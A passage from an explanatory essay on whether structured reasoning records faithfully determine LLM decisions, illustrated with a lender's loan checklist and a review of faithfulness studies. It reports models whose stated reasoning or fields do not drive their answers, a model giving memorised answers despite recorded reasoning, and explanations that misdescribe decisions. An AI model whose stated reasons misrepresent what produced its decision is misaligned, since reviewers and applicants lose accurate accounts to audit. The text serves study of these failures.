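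This explanation is incomplete. The strongest instructions told the models to follow the fields even when they conflicted with the input, and many still didn't. It also doesn't explain why models ignore corrected fields, since corrections remove the conflict by making the fields agree with the input.

A model might also fail because it applies the rule badly. Suppose a model always works from its checklist but makes a random mistake applying the rule 17% of the time. It would agree with the rule in 83% of cases before the edit and 83% after. It would agree both times in only 69% of cases (0.83 × 0.83), which leaves a gap of 14 points even though the model never ignored an edit. Qwen3-235B's scores on RiceChem were almost the same, at 0.83, 0.83 and 0.70.

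On CRUXEval, the same model's agreement fell from 0.74 before the edit to 0.17 after. Random mistakes can't explain this drop, because working out the output from an edited trace shouldn't be much harder than from the original. The lender should therefore look at agreement before and after the edit as well as the gap between them.

The tool doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removes both problems. The model no longer has to apply the rule, and it no longer has a place to write its own decision. Somov and colleagues give both explanations. They conclude that the gap is "largely computational", but say that on CRUXEval the strong models were actively bypassing the trace.

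The lender could separate the two by giving the model the edited checklist and the rule, but not the application. Any mistakes that remain must come from applying the rule. If the mistakes disappear, the model was probably relying on the application instead of the checklist.

The experimental setup also limits what the results mean for a system like the lender's:

- The researchers turned off the thinking mode of the Qwen models. With hidden thinking on, a decision reached there could survive any edit to the fields.
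- They extracted the fields with simple text patterns and didn't enforce a schema. A mask would have prevented unreadable answers, which may explain some of the small models' failures, but it wouldn't have made a model use its checklist.
- All twelve models were open ones from 2024 and 2025. Most commercial services don't give researchers enough control over a model's reasoning to run the test.

### What the test can miss

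The test covers only the link between the fields and the decision. Suppose the lender adds a field for whether the applicant's income is stable, and the model marks it false more often for applicants from certain postcodes. The model can pass the test because its decision follows that field, even though the postcode affects who gets a loan.

To catch this, the lender has to edit the application instead of the record and see whether the fields change. In one case from *The Paradox of Robustness*, an applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule for refinancing a mortgage requires 680, so raising the score to 700 should turn a denial into an approval. Across all the paper's cases, the models responded correctly to such changes 82.2% of the time. Changing the postcode, unlike changing the credit score, should not affect the decision.

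*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) raises the broader objection that the tokens a model writes before its answer can be essential to that answer without explaining it. Its example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To get 42, the program needs the numbers it has already written: 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. Changing one of them would change the result, but someone who saw only the list couldn't tell how the program combined them.

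The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24. The program would work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value. A schema gives a field a name and a list of allowed values, but it can't ensure that the model uses the field the way its name suggests.

Editing text may also make the reasons look more important than they are. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text edits with activation patching, a stricter test that replaces some of the model's internal values with values from a different run. By that test, about three quarters of the stated steps mattered to the answer. Text edits gave a higher figure in every condition, with the largest difference on the easiest problems. The study used two small Qwen3 models on simple lookup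 tasks, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. It recommends treating scores from text edits as upper limits.

### Tests of free-text reasoning

Researchers tested ordinary written reasoning before they tested checklists. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put a bias into the prompt, such as a suggested wrong answer or a different order of the options. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how this could change a model's answer with no corresponding change in its stated reasoning. The reasoning then leaves out something that affected the answer, just as the loan record leaves out the postcode.

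Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used four tests:

- Ask for the answer before the reasoning is finished. If the answer is the same, the rest of the reasoning may not have been needed.
- Insert a mistake, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
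- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the model didn't need the content.

The second test is an earlier form of the one for checklists. The main difference is that in the second test the model can keep reasoning after the mistake and may correct it, whereas Somov and colleagues let the model write only the final answer.

In *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), Paul and colleagues measured how much of a question's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning and how much bypasses it. For the twelve models they tested, the proportions varied widely between tasks.

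Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran the most extensive recent test, *RFEval*. They inserted flawed reasoning at the start of twelve open reasoning models' thinking on 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task. They counted a model as faithful if its reasoning and answer were consistent with each other, both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed the reasoning or the answer.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most often, a model accepted the flawed reasoning but then gave a different answer, or dropped the reasoning without saying what was wrong with it. Faithfulness was lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in legal questions (70%). The low score for code fits the CRUXEval results.

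Han and colleagues treat a model as consistent if it openly rejects the inserted reasoning and identifies the flaw. The model can't do this if the decision is the only field left to fill in on the checklist. The lender could add a field just before the decision where the model reports any conflict between the checklist and the application. If the model didn't follow an edited checklist, it could then explain why, and the loan officer could decide whether the checklist or the application was right.

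Training also affected faithfulness. In two families of seven-billion-parameter models, the versions trained on worked examples were faithful about 60% of the time. When developers added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the figures fell to 46% and 51%. This may be because the rewards don't depend on whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

A high score for accuracy isn't evidence of faithfulness. Han and colleagues found no significant link between the two after allowing for differences between models and tasks. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, reached a similar result by comparing how strongly a model relied on each earlier step with which steps the argument logically needed. When a model relied on more than its stated argument could account for, it tended to be less certain of its answer, but it wasn't consistently more likely to be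 wrong. A lender therefore still needs to run the intervention test, even if the model has a good record on past loans.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

The best reply to the sceptics comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. For the lender, their test would go like this:

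1. The lender's model decides on an application and explains why.
2. A second model sees the application and the decision, but not the explanation. It predicts what the lender's model would decide for a similar applicant.
3. The second model predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The lender's model decides on the similar applicant, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

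$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the second model is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most of the cases described real people, and the models had to predict things like heart disease, income or whether an employee would quit. The explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%.

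Any sensible explanation might help a little, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. The gains fell in all five families, so a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. But the replacements still gave about nine tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the original model's reasons.

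Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

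When the models predicted incomes, changes in education and occupation were linked to more misleading explanations, but changes in protected characteristics (sex, race and age) weren't. That is mildly reassuring for a lender worried about hidden discrimination, but these results are averages. A model's explanations could be accurate in general and still omit the effect of a postcode in a few hundred cases.

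These results are compatible with the failed intervention tests. Mayne and colleagues placed some explanations before the answer and others after it, and those that came after can't have influenced the answer. A model can describe its criteria fairly well without using the description to decide. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, the explanations have some explanatory faithfulness, while the intervention tests measure causal faithfulness.

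The lender can therefore use the two tests for different purposes. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the outcome needs explanations that predict decisions. When a loan officer corrects a field, the decision will change in response only if the field drives it, and the evidence that fields drive decisions is much weaker than the evidence that explanations predict them.

### Are fields more faithful than free text?

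No study yet seems to run the same intervention test on both structured reasons and free text, though a few experiments come close. Scores from different studies can't substitute for this comparison because the models, tasks and edits all differ.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four small models to write their reasoning as JSON. Each entry was either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier entries, so software could run the whole list and get an answer. The models also stated an answer of their own. The researchers then edited the JSON and measured how often the stated answer matched it both before and after:

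| Method | iGSM (arithmetic) | MATH (competition problems) | ProofWriter (logic) | GSM8K+ (altered arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 2.1% | 1.7% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Training on examples | 44.0% | 21.4% | 49.4% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning as well | 48.2% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 0% |

Training clearly helped, partly because one of the rewards was for giving the same answer as the JSON. But every row in the table uses JSON, so the experiment doesn't test the paper's suggestion that these models are more faithful than ones that reason in prose, though the suggestion may be right.

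The zeros for GSM8K+ are the clearest example of a good record that had no effect on the answer. GSM8K+ consists of school mathematics questions in which the symbols +, −, × and ÷ have new meanings, which the prompt explains. After training, Qwen3-4B wrote JSON that led to the right answer 44.3% of the time. The answer it stated was right only 0.2% of the time, but matched the answer to the original question 42.0% of the time. The model had apparently memorized the old answers and gave those instead of using the reasoning it had recorded.

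*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* provides another near-comparison. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to list the signs of a positive or negative opinion one by one, much as a checklist would, raised the share of necessary steps from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

*The Paradox of Robustness* tested a single field in its form, `inadmissible_facts_ignored`, by removing it. In this field, the models listed emotional details that they weren't supposed to consider. They ignored those details just as well without the field, although a reader would naturally assume that writing the list helped.

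The lender could make the direct comparison itself by having the same model assess the same applications twice, once with the four-field checklist and once in a paragraph covering the same four points, with the same decision rule. It would then change the same fact in both versions and count how often the decision changed to match. The checklist is much easier to edit because each fact appears in only one place. A paragraph may mention the short time in the job near the start and again at the end, and the comparison is fair only if the lender changes both mentions.

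## Checking the fields and computing the decision in code

The surest way to make the fields determine the decision is to have the model fill in only the intermediate fields, then have an ordinary program check them and compute the decision from a written rule. A reader can then follow exactly how the decision follows from the fields, but still can't see how the model arrived at the fields.

### A rule for the loan record

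Suppose an applicant's payslip lists base pay of $4,000, overtime of $600 and gross pay of $4,600. The form lists total repayments of $1,640 a month, including the new loan. The lender counts overtime as income only if it is regular. The model returns this record, with no `decision`, `reasons` or debt ratio:

```json
{
  "regular_income": { "passage": "Base pay: $4,000", "value": 4000 },
  "repayments": { "passage": "Total repayments: $1,640", "value": 1640 },
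  "income_matches_payslips": { "passage": "Base pay: $4,000", "finding": "yes" }
}
```

The program supplies the missing parts:

```python
def decide(record, application_text):
    income = record["regular_income"]
    repayments = record["repayments"]

    # Check the fields
    for field in (income, repayments):
        if field["value"] is None:
            return "refer", "a figure is missing"
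        if not field["passage"] or field["passage"] not in application_text:
            return "refer", "a quotation is not in the application"
    if income["value"] <= 0 or repayments["value"] < 0:
        return "refer", "a figure is out of range"
    if record["income_matches_payslips"]["finding"] != "yes":
        return "refer", "the payslips do not confirm the income"

    # Apply the policy
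    ratio = repayments["value"] / income["value"]
    if ratio < 0.36:
        return "approve", "ratio below 0.36"
    if ratio > 0.45:
        return "deny", "ratio above 0.45"
    return "refer", "ratio between 0.36 and 0.45"
```

For this applicant, both figures are present and in range, both quotations appear in the application, and the payslips confirm the income. The ratio is 1,640 / 4,000, or 0.41. The policy requires judgement at that level, so the program returns "refer".

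Now suppose a loan officer decides that the overtime is regular and changes the income to $4,600. The checks pass as before, but the ratio falls to 0.357 and the program returns "approve". Other edits are just as easy to trace:

| Change to the record | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.410 | refer: ratio between 0.36 and 0.45 |
| Income of 4,600, quoting "Gross pay: $4,600" | 0.357 | approve: ratio below 0.36 |
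| Repayments of 1,840, quoting "Total repayments: $1,840" | Not calculated | refer: a quotation is not in the application |
| Finding of "unknown" | Not calculated | refer: the payslips do not confirm the income |

### What a reader can check

Anyone with the record, the application and the program can repeat the last step and get the same decision. This design passes the intervention test by construction, because the same rule both defines the correct decision and produces it. In *Breaking the Chain*, the tool closed most of the gap, but the model still had to call it correctly. When a loan officer corrects a misread payslip, the program recomputes the decision from the corrected value. The stated reason is also faithful for this step, because it names the line of the program that produced the result.

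Computing the outcome in code also prevents a model from contradicting its own findings. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for doctors' bills. Software looks up each billing code in a catalog and checks quantities and conflicts between codes. The model only judges whether the medical notes support each item, contradict it or leave out something required. The software then applies a fixed order of priority to these findings to determine the outcome.

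One test bill included a billing code that wasn't in the catalog. When Qwen3-14B handled the whole task, it wrote that no rule applied to that code but still approved the bill. When a program computed the decision, the missing rule automatically led to "not evaluable".

However, the loan record does not show why the model wrote 4,000 instead of 4,600. That choice determined whether the applicant got an immediate approval.

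### How a postcode can still affect the decision

Suppose two people submit identical payslips showing six months of overtime, and their applications differ only in postcode. The model treats one applicant's overtime as regular and quotes the gross pay, but quotes the base pay for the other. The program approves the first applicant and refers the second.

Both quotations are genuine, and the program applied the same rule to both people. A reviewer could read all the code without finding a postcode. Each record looks reasonable by itself, since a careful person could count the overtime or leave it out.

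*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a similar pattern in free text. A model gave the same answer to two questions with opposite correct answers, and its reasoning looked plausible both times because the model applied its standards inconsistently.

Besides changing the postcode and rerunning the model, the lender can hide the postcode from the model. This design makes that easier because the model no longer judges the application as a whole. To fill in `regular_income`, the model needs only the payslips and a definition of regular income. This isn't a complete solution, because a payslip may include the employer's address.

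A badly chosen field can also hand the decision back to the model. If the lender adds an `overall_risk` field and the program denies every application marked "high", the model is really making the decision. Senatorov and colleagues guarded against this when they had GPT-4o write example calculations for training. They required the last step to be an operation, because otherwise a calculation could state the right answer without using the steps before it.

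### Running the model's reasoning as a program

This design follows *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), which splits problem-solving into two stages. A language model translates the question into a program with comments, and a solver runs the program to get the answer. For a question about 3 parked cars and 2 more arriving, the model writes one line of Python for each number and a third line that adds them, and running the code gives 5.

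With OpenAI's Codex model, this method beat ordinary step-by-step prompting and two other baselines on 8 of 10 sets of problems. It scored 72.3% on GSM8K, compared with 63.3% for step-by-step prompting. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points when the model had to work out the answer from its own program instead of using the solver. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so the solver would probably add much less accuracy now.

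The guarantee covers only the solver's stage. Lyu and colleagues call the translation stage "still opaque", because nothing explains how the model turned the question into a program. A similar system, *Logic-LM* (2023), guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. But an explanation can be faithful even when it contains a mistake. If the model misreads an income of $4,000 as $400 and the program denies the loan, the lender's record shows exactly why, and the applicant can point to the mistake.

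Mistakes are harder to notice when the answer is right. On a set of yes-or-no questions that needed general knowledge, human raters judged only 66.7% of the programs that produced correct answers to be fully correct. One program correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but it included the false claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

Senatorov and colleagues had their models write calculations in JSON, then ran those calculations instead of using the answers the models stated. This avoids the problem of memorized answers on GSM8K+. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 35% on GSM8K+ and 59% on iGSM, compared with 24% and 49% for the best free-text training method.

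On the MATH competition problems, though, the calculations scored 19% and the best free-text method scored 61%. Senatorov and colleagues think this is partly because the models had already seen many MATH solutions in prose. They also note that the method suits only tasks whose reasoning can be written as explicit steps. On GSM8K+, 72% to 87% of the errors came from choosing the wrong operation or formula, which the software then carried out as written.

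### Checks that a schema can't make

A domain verifier is a program that checks a record against the facts and rules of a particular business. In Li's study of restaurant orders, schema mode barely changed the largest model's accuracy, which was 81.3% with it and 83.0% without it. In schema mode, the model chose the right status for 98.7% of orders, so most of its errors must have been in the items and dietary constraints.

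A verifier could catch some of these errors easily. One model put pineapple on a burger, and a program could look up the allowed additions and reject the order. But when a customer asked for "two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", the same model put avocado on both. The restaurant sells that combination, so checking the menu wouldn't catch the error.

Allergies are more dangerous. A verifier can compare a dish's ingredients with the customer's allergies, but if it takes the allergies from the model's record, it depends on the model having copied them correctly. Across the four models, 4.7% of the records in schema mode did not correctly preserve a stated allergen. If "peanuts" is missing from the record, the verifier will approve the satay noodles for a customer who is allergic to peanuts. It would be safer to have the customer tick a box and send that answer directly to the verifier.

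Li recommends rejecting any order that fails a check and asking the customer to clarify, instead of letting software repair the parts that affect safety. Li didn't measure how much a verifier would help in practice. The study's checks compared each order with a correct answer prepared in advance, which a restaurant wouldn't have.

Keerthana and Gupta (2026) measured the effect of removing the verifier from *CLAIRE*, a system that fills in healthcare forms, such as insurance claims, from existing records. They made 500 artificial records and a second copy in which some records had planted errors, such as reversed dates, negative amounts and badly formed provider numbers. The full system completed every form correctly. Without the verifier, it still completed all the clean forms, but its success rate on the second set fell to 50%.

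We can learn little about language models from these results, because ordinary code filled in the forms and ignored what the model wrote. The planted errors also matched the verifier's rules, and the records contained the correct values for the system to copy. When two small Qwen models chose the values themselves, with the schema and the corrections available, they completed 90% and 84% of the forms in the second set.

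The more useful result for the lender came when Keerthana and Gupta removed some of the stored corrections. CLAIRE then stopped 31.4% of the forms and sent them to staff, and none of the unsupported cases got through. But a format check can't detect a correctly formatted provider number that belongs to someone else. Similarly, the lender's program would accept an income of $4,600 whether or not the overtime was regular.

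### Right values in the wrong records

A model can also copy every value correctly and attach it to the wrong person. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 48 records at a time and complete instructions for arranging them into nested JSON. In a version about schools, each student had to go under the right class. The task required no interpretation, and a simple program could have done it.

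Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Larger models did much better. Gemma 4 31B got 23 of the 24 main tasks completely right, but only 12 of 24 when the tasks used a different, deeply nested structure.

A schema can rule out some nesting mistakes, but it can't determine which class a student belongs to. In the researchers' artificial data, 98.6% of the misplaced values they could trace had moved with the rest of their record, so a check that compares the fields within one record would find nothing wrong.

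This could easily happen with the lender's form for guarantors. If the model puts Ben's income under Ana's name, the quotation is genuine and the program divides correctly, but the ratio combines Ana's repayments with Ben's income.

Zhang and colleagues found two changes that worked well together:

- Sort the input into the same order as the output, so that the model doesn't have to gather each group's records from different places.
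- Have the model write each record as a separate entry labeled with its full path, such as the school, class and student, and let a program build the nested structure.

With both changes, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters solved every new artificial task and 48 tasks built from real protein data. Sorting requires knowing in advance which record belongs where. A lender usually knows who each payslip belongs to, so it could also label each document with the person's name and have the program check that each quotation comes from the right person's documents.

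Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested a system at Erste Bank in Austria that used Claude Opus 4.8 to check business loans against the bank's policy. The system found 11 of 13 known policy exceptions. It missed one because the application included conditions from an earlier loan, and Claude couldn't determine which loan they applied to.

### Whether code makes decisions more accurate

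Moving the decision into code doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Hölter and colleagues compared their system with the same models handling each bill in a single step. These are the results on 36 test bills:

| Model | Correct, with code | Correct, model alone | Wrongly approved, with code | Wrongly approved, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
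| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Part of the loss came from requiring evidence. If the model judged that the notes supported or contradicted an item, it had to quote them word for word, or the system discarded the judgement. Across two versions of the system, 21 judgements were discarded this way, 19 of which were correct. In one case, Gemma correctly identified that a doctor had billed for an examination that, according to the notes, didn't happen. It gave no quotation, so the system returned "not evaluable" instead of rejecting the bill.

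A useless quotation can also easily meet the requirement, since a single matching letter or digit is enough. The lender's program has the same weakness. It could require the quotation to contain the figure, but that wouldn't show that the figure was the right one to use.

The test was small. Claude wrote the first drafts of the bills, two of the researchers edited them, and each model ran only once. Still, the results suggest that the lender should measure accuracy before and after moving its rule into code.

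In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) give a different reason for using code: a model's behavior can change without warning. They tested rules with nested exceptions. For example, a lender might require payslips from everyone except self-employed applicants, but still require them if the applicant's business is less than two years old.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under a made-up law on certifying spacecraft. When the researchers repeated the seven failed cases ten times each, it got all 70 attempts wrong. By April, under the same name, the model got most of those cases right. That was an improvement, but a lender relying on the model would have been applying its policy differently without knowing it, whereas a rule in code stays the same until somebody edits it.

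Simpson and colleagues use language models to write the rules and a separate engine to apply them. The engine matched the expected answer in all 225 of their main test cases, but this mainly shows that it follows the rules as written. A mistake in a rule would affect every applicant, which makes it more harmful than a single bad judgement but also easier to find. The study comes from Aethis, the company that develops the engine.

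### Decisions that don't fit a rule

Many decisions have no agreed rule to put into code. Erste Bank's policy has 90 numbered paragraphs, and Voboril's system extracted only 34 to 36 checkable rules in each of five attempts. It left out paragraphs that define terms, describe procedures or set out who must approve a loan. The bank also has 16 formal exceptions that staff may allow under certain conditions.

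Even the extracted rules were descriptions for Claude to apply, not code. Claude marked 2 of 396 checks as needing manual review, one of them because the requirements for capital and cash flow were unclear. Another 25 lacked information, mostly because a rule referred to documents that the system couldn't open. Voboril concludes that some rules require business judgement and that the system can't replace a full manual review.

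The lender could replace the judgement with a rule. For example, it could approve applicants with ratios from 36% to 45% if they have been in their job for at least a year, and deny the rest. Every decision would then be easy to trace. But a nurse who changed hospitals five months ago after a ten-year career would get the same answer as someone with only five months of work experience.

Any information without a field is also lost. An applicant's car loan might end next month, which would cut repayments by $310. A loan officer would take that into account, but the program can't, because the record has no field for it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same weakness in systems that translate problems for a solver, where the translation can lose information the solver needs.

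The lender can reduce this loss by adding a field for other relevant facts and having the program send an application to a loan officer whenever the model fills in that field. The model could then flag an unusual case, but it couldn't deny the loan by itself. The lender would have to monitor how often the model uses the field. If the model fills it in for every applicant, loan officers will have to read every application, and if it does so more often for applicants from certain postcodes, they will wait longer for a decision.

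## Reading and auditing the records

Loan officers have to read the applications that the system refers to them, and auditors have to check the decisions made without one. Studies disagree about whether a structured explanation helps a reader find a mistake in a single answer. The better argument for structure is that it lets an auditor compare thousands of records, but the comparison works only if the model's reasons are stable and the lender stores more than the records.

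### One explanation in four displays

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 125 students each judged ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems and pointed out the wrong step in any that seemed incorrect. The reasoning was the same for everyone, but each student saw it in one of four displays: plain step-by-step text (usually called chain-of-thought), highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, lines of pseudo-code, or a graph that linked each figure to the next.

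| Display | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between pairs of displays were not statistically significant. The paper reports identical overall test results for judgements, wrong steps and time, which must be a copying mistake, but the separate comparisons with plain text still support the accuracy results.

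The first column is weaker evidence than it looks because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than the average for any display. The second column is more convincing because being suspicious of every solution doesn't help a student find the wrong step. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. These matter more to a lender, because most of its records will probably be right.

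The interactive displays also differed from plain text in several ways. They put the problem next to the explanation, summarized its figures and gave each figure the same color throughout. Any of these features could have helped more than the structure did. The lender could easily copy them, because a record with a `passage` field lets software open the payslip next to the record and highlight the quoted line.

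### Six ways of writing the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, got nearly the opposite result. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and kept only the 27 it got right in all six. They then planted errors in some of the solutions and showed the solutions to 50 people.

| Format | Chosen as favorite | False alarms on correct solutions | Found the planted error |
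|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both tests, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, though it had produced the most false alarms.

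Each person checked one problem for errors, once in each format, so these percentages are based on few judgements, and the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is a difference of only a few people. Seeing the same problem six times also made the later versions easier to check. The random order spread this advantage across the formats but made the results noisier.

The two studies changed different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and improved the display. Lim and colleagues had the model write a different text for each format, and a plan or a template gives the reader more to check. This gives the lender a reason to display a few fields well and not add fields such as `approach` or `plan`. Neither study tested JSON records or professional reviewers, so the lender would need to test both choices with its own staff.

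### Catching errors and feeling confident

An explanation may make a reader trust an answer more without helping them spot wrong answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with 19 students and 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations (about 127 of 152 judgements) and 80.9% with them (about 123 of 152), so the explanations made no clear difference to accuracy.

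Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure that a reader can't do well on by accepting everything. It sorts answers into four groups:

- Wrong answers that a reader accepts without an explanation.
- Wrong answers that a reader rejects without one.
- Right answers that a reader rejects without one.
- Right answers that a reader accepts without one.

If $v_1$ to $v_4$ are the shares of each group that readers judge correctly once they see the explanation, the score is

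$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4)$$

Suppose 90% of the lender's decisions are right and a loan officer approves every record without reading it. The officer is right 90% of the time but scores 0.5 on this measure, with 0 for both groups of wrong decisions and 1 for both groups of right ones.

For larger tests, the researchers used three small language models as readers. The most accurate models tended to write explanations that scored among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognize. Training on human preferences had a similar effect, cutting $v_1$ on school mathematics from 0.72 to 0.60 for one eight-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent and therefore more convincing.

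Two methods that added new information helped the readers, but rewording the explanations or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence did not. For mathematics, the model compared its explanation with its other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions it used an outside fact-check. The lender could similarly run each application several times and show the loan officer where the records disagree.

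Lim and colleagues found that people can be willing to rely on a format even when they often miss errors in it. People rated their willingness to rely on the plan format at 3.88 out of 5, second only to the step-by-step format at 4.04. But they found the planted error in only 57.1% of the plans, compared with 95.5% of the step-by-step solutions.

A lender can measure loan officers' accuracy and confidence separately by having them review a sample of records, some with planted errors. It should track the share of errors they catch, the share of sound records they wrongly challenge, and how confident they feel. If a new record format raises only their confidence, the lender shouldn't adopt it.

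### Explanations modeled on professional writing

Lawyers and military officers often state a conclusion first and then defend it. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt based on this convention, which tells the model to commit to an answer, set out the facts, connect them to the answer in the language of the field, and restate the conclusion.

Four open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered 1,618 yes-or-no questions about law, medicine and finance. They averaged 83.9% with this format, 78.6% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 80.9% with no explanation. The format was therefore only 3 points better than giving no explanation.

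When the researchers removed the instructions about presentation, the average fell to 51.0%. On the financial questions it fell to 35.1%, although bare answers had scored 94.3%. Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the scoring software probably couldn't find the answer in many of the responses. If so, part of the format's benefit is that it makes answers easier to find.

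Qian and colleagues also scored each response on six features of its writing, such as whether the answer was clear and whether the facts were specific. All six correlated with correct answers, with coefficients of 0.20 to 0.42. The strongest, a clear answer, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in correctness. Qian and colleagues group three of the features under "faithfulness", but these measure things like the use of specialist terms and phrases such as "based on", which can't show what produced the decision.

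Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a response can score well and still contain factual errors, and that structured justifications may make wrong answers more convincing. They didn't test the format on human readers.

The model should write its findings before its decision. The software can still display the decision at the top of the screen, which suits a busy loan officer.

### Looking for signs of error

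The pilot in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* found no reliable gain from using explanations and structured fields to check a model's labels. In the rest of the study, a simpler signal, the confidence of a small specialized classifier, did help to find errors. Among the 10% of predictions the classifier was least confident about, 34% to 45% were wrong, depending on the dataset, compared with 8% to 20% of all predictions.

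Correcting the errors was much harder. In one set of Slovenian news articles, 90 of the 216 least confident predictions were wrong. A 27-billion-parameter language model reviewed all 216 and, in the better of two versions, corrected 11 errors but changed 9 right predictions to wrong ones. For the lender, this is a reason to send doubtful cases to a person instead of a second model. The lender would first have to check that its model is less confident when it is wrong, since many large models are almost equally confident in right and wrong answers.

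### Stable decisions with unstable reasons

Before counting the reasons a model gives, an auditor needs to know whether it would give the same reason again for the same input. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models judge whether 320 AI-written texts, such as performance reviews, followed their instructions. Each model judged every text 90 times at temperature zero, returning JSON with a justification and a yes-or-no answer.

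The answers agreed more than 99% of the time, but the justifications often didn't. Shergadwala grouped the justifications that gave essentially the same evidence and measured

$$R = \frac{\text{runs in the largest group}}{\text{all runs}}$$

The results depended on what the model had to check:

| Question | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Is the review no longer than 200 words? | 19% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
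| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does the review contain a specific required phrase? | 99% |

A model asked whether a text is under 200 words might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. It answers "yes" both times, but at least one count is wrong. Similarly, a lender's model could report a debt ratio of 0.47 one day and 0.52 the next for the same application, and deny the loan both times. Calculating the ratio in code prevents this inconsistency.

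Some of the low scores are less worrying because a career statement may contain several action-oriented words. A model that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in another could be right both times, but the measure counts this as disagreement. The measure also doesn't test whether the answers are correct.

Unstable reasons are a serious problem for the lender even when the decision never changes. If the model outputs the debt ratio as the main reason in half its runs for the same application and the new job in the other half, chance determines which reason the applicant hears, and counts of reasons are partly noise. The lender can test for this by running a few hundred applications five times each and measuring how often the main reason stays the same.

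### Comparing many records

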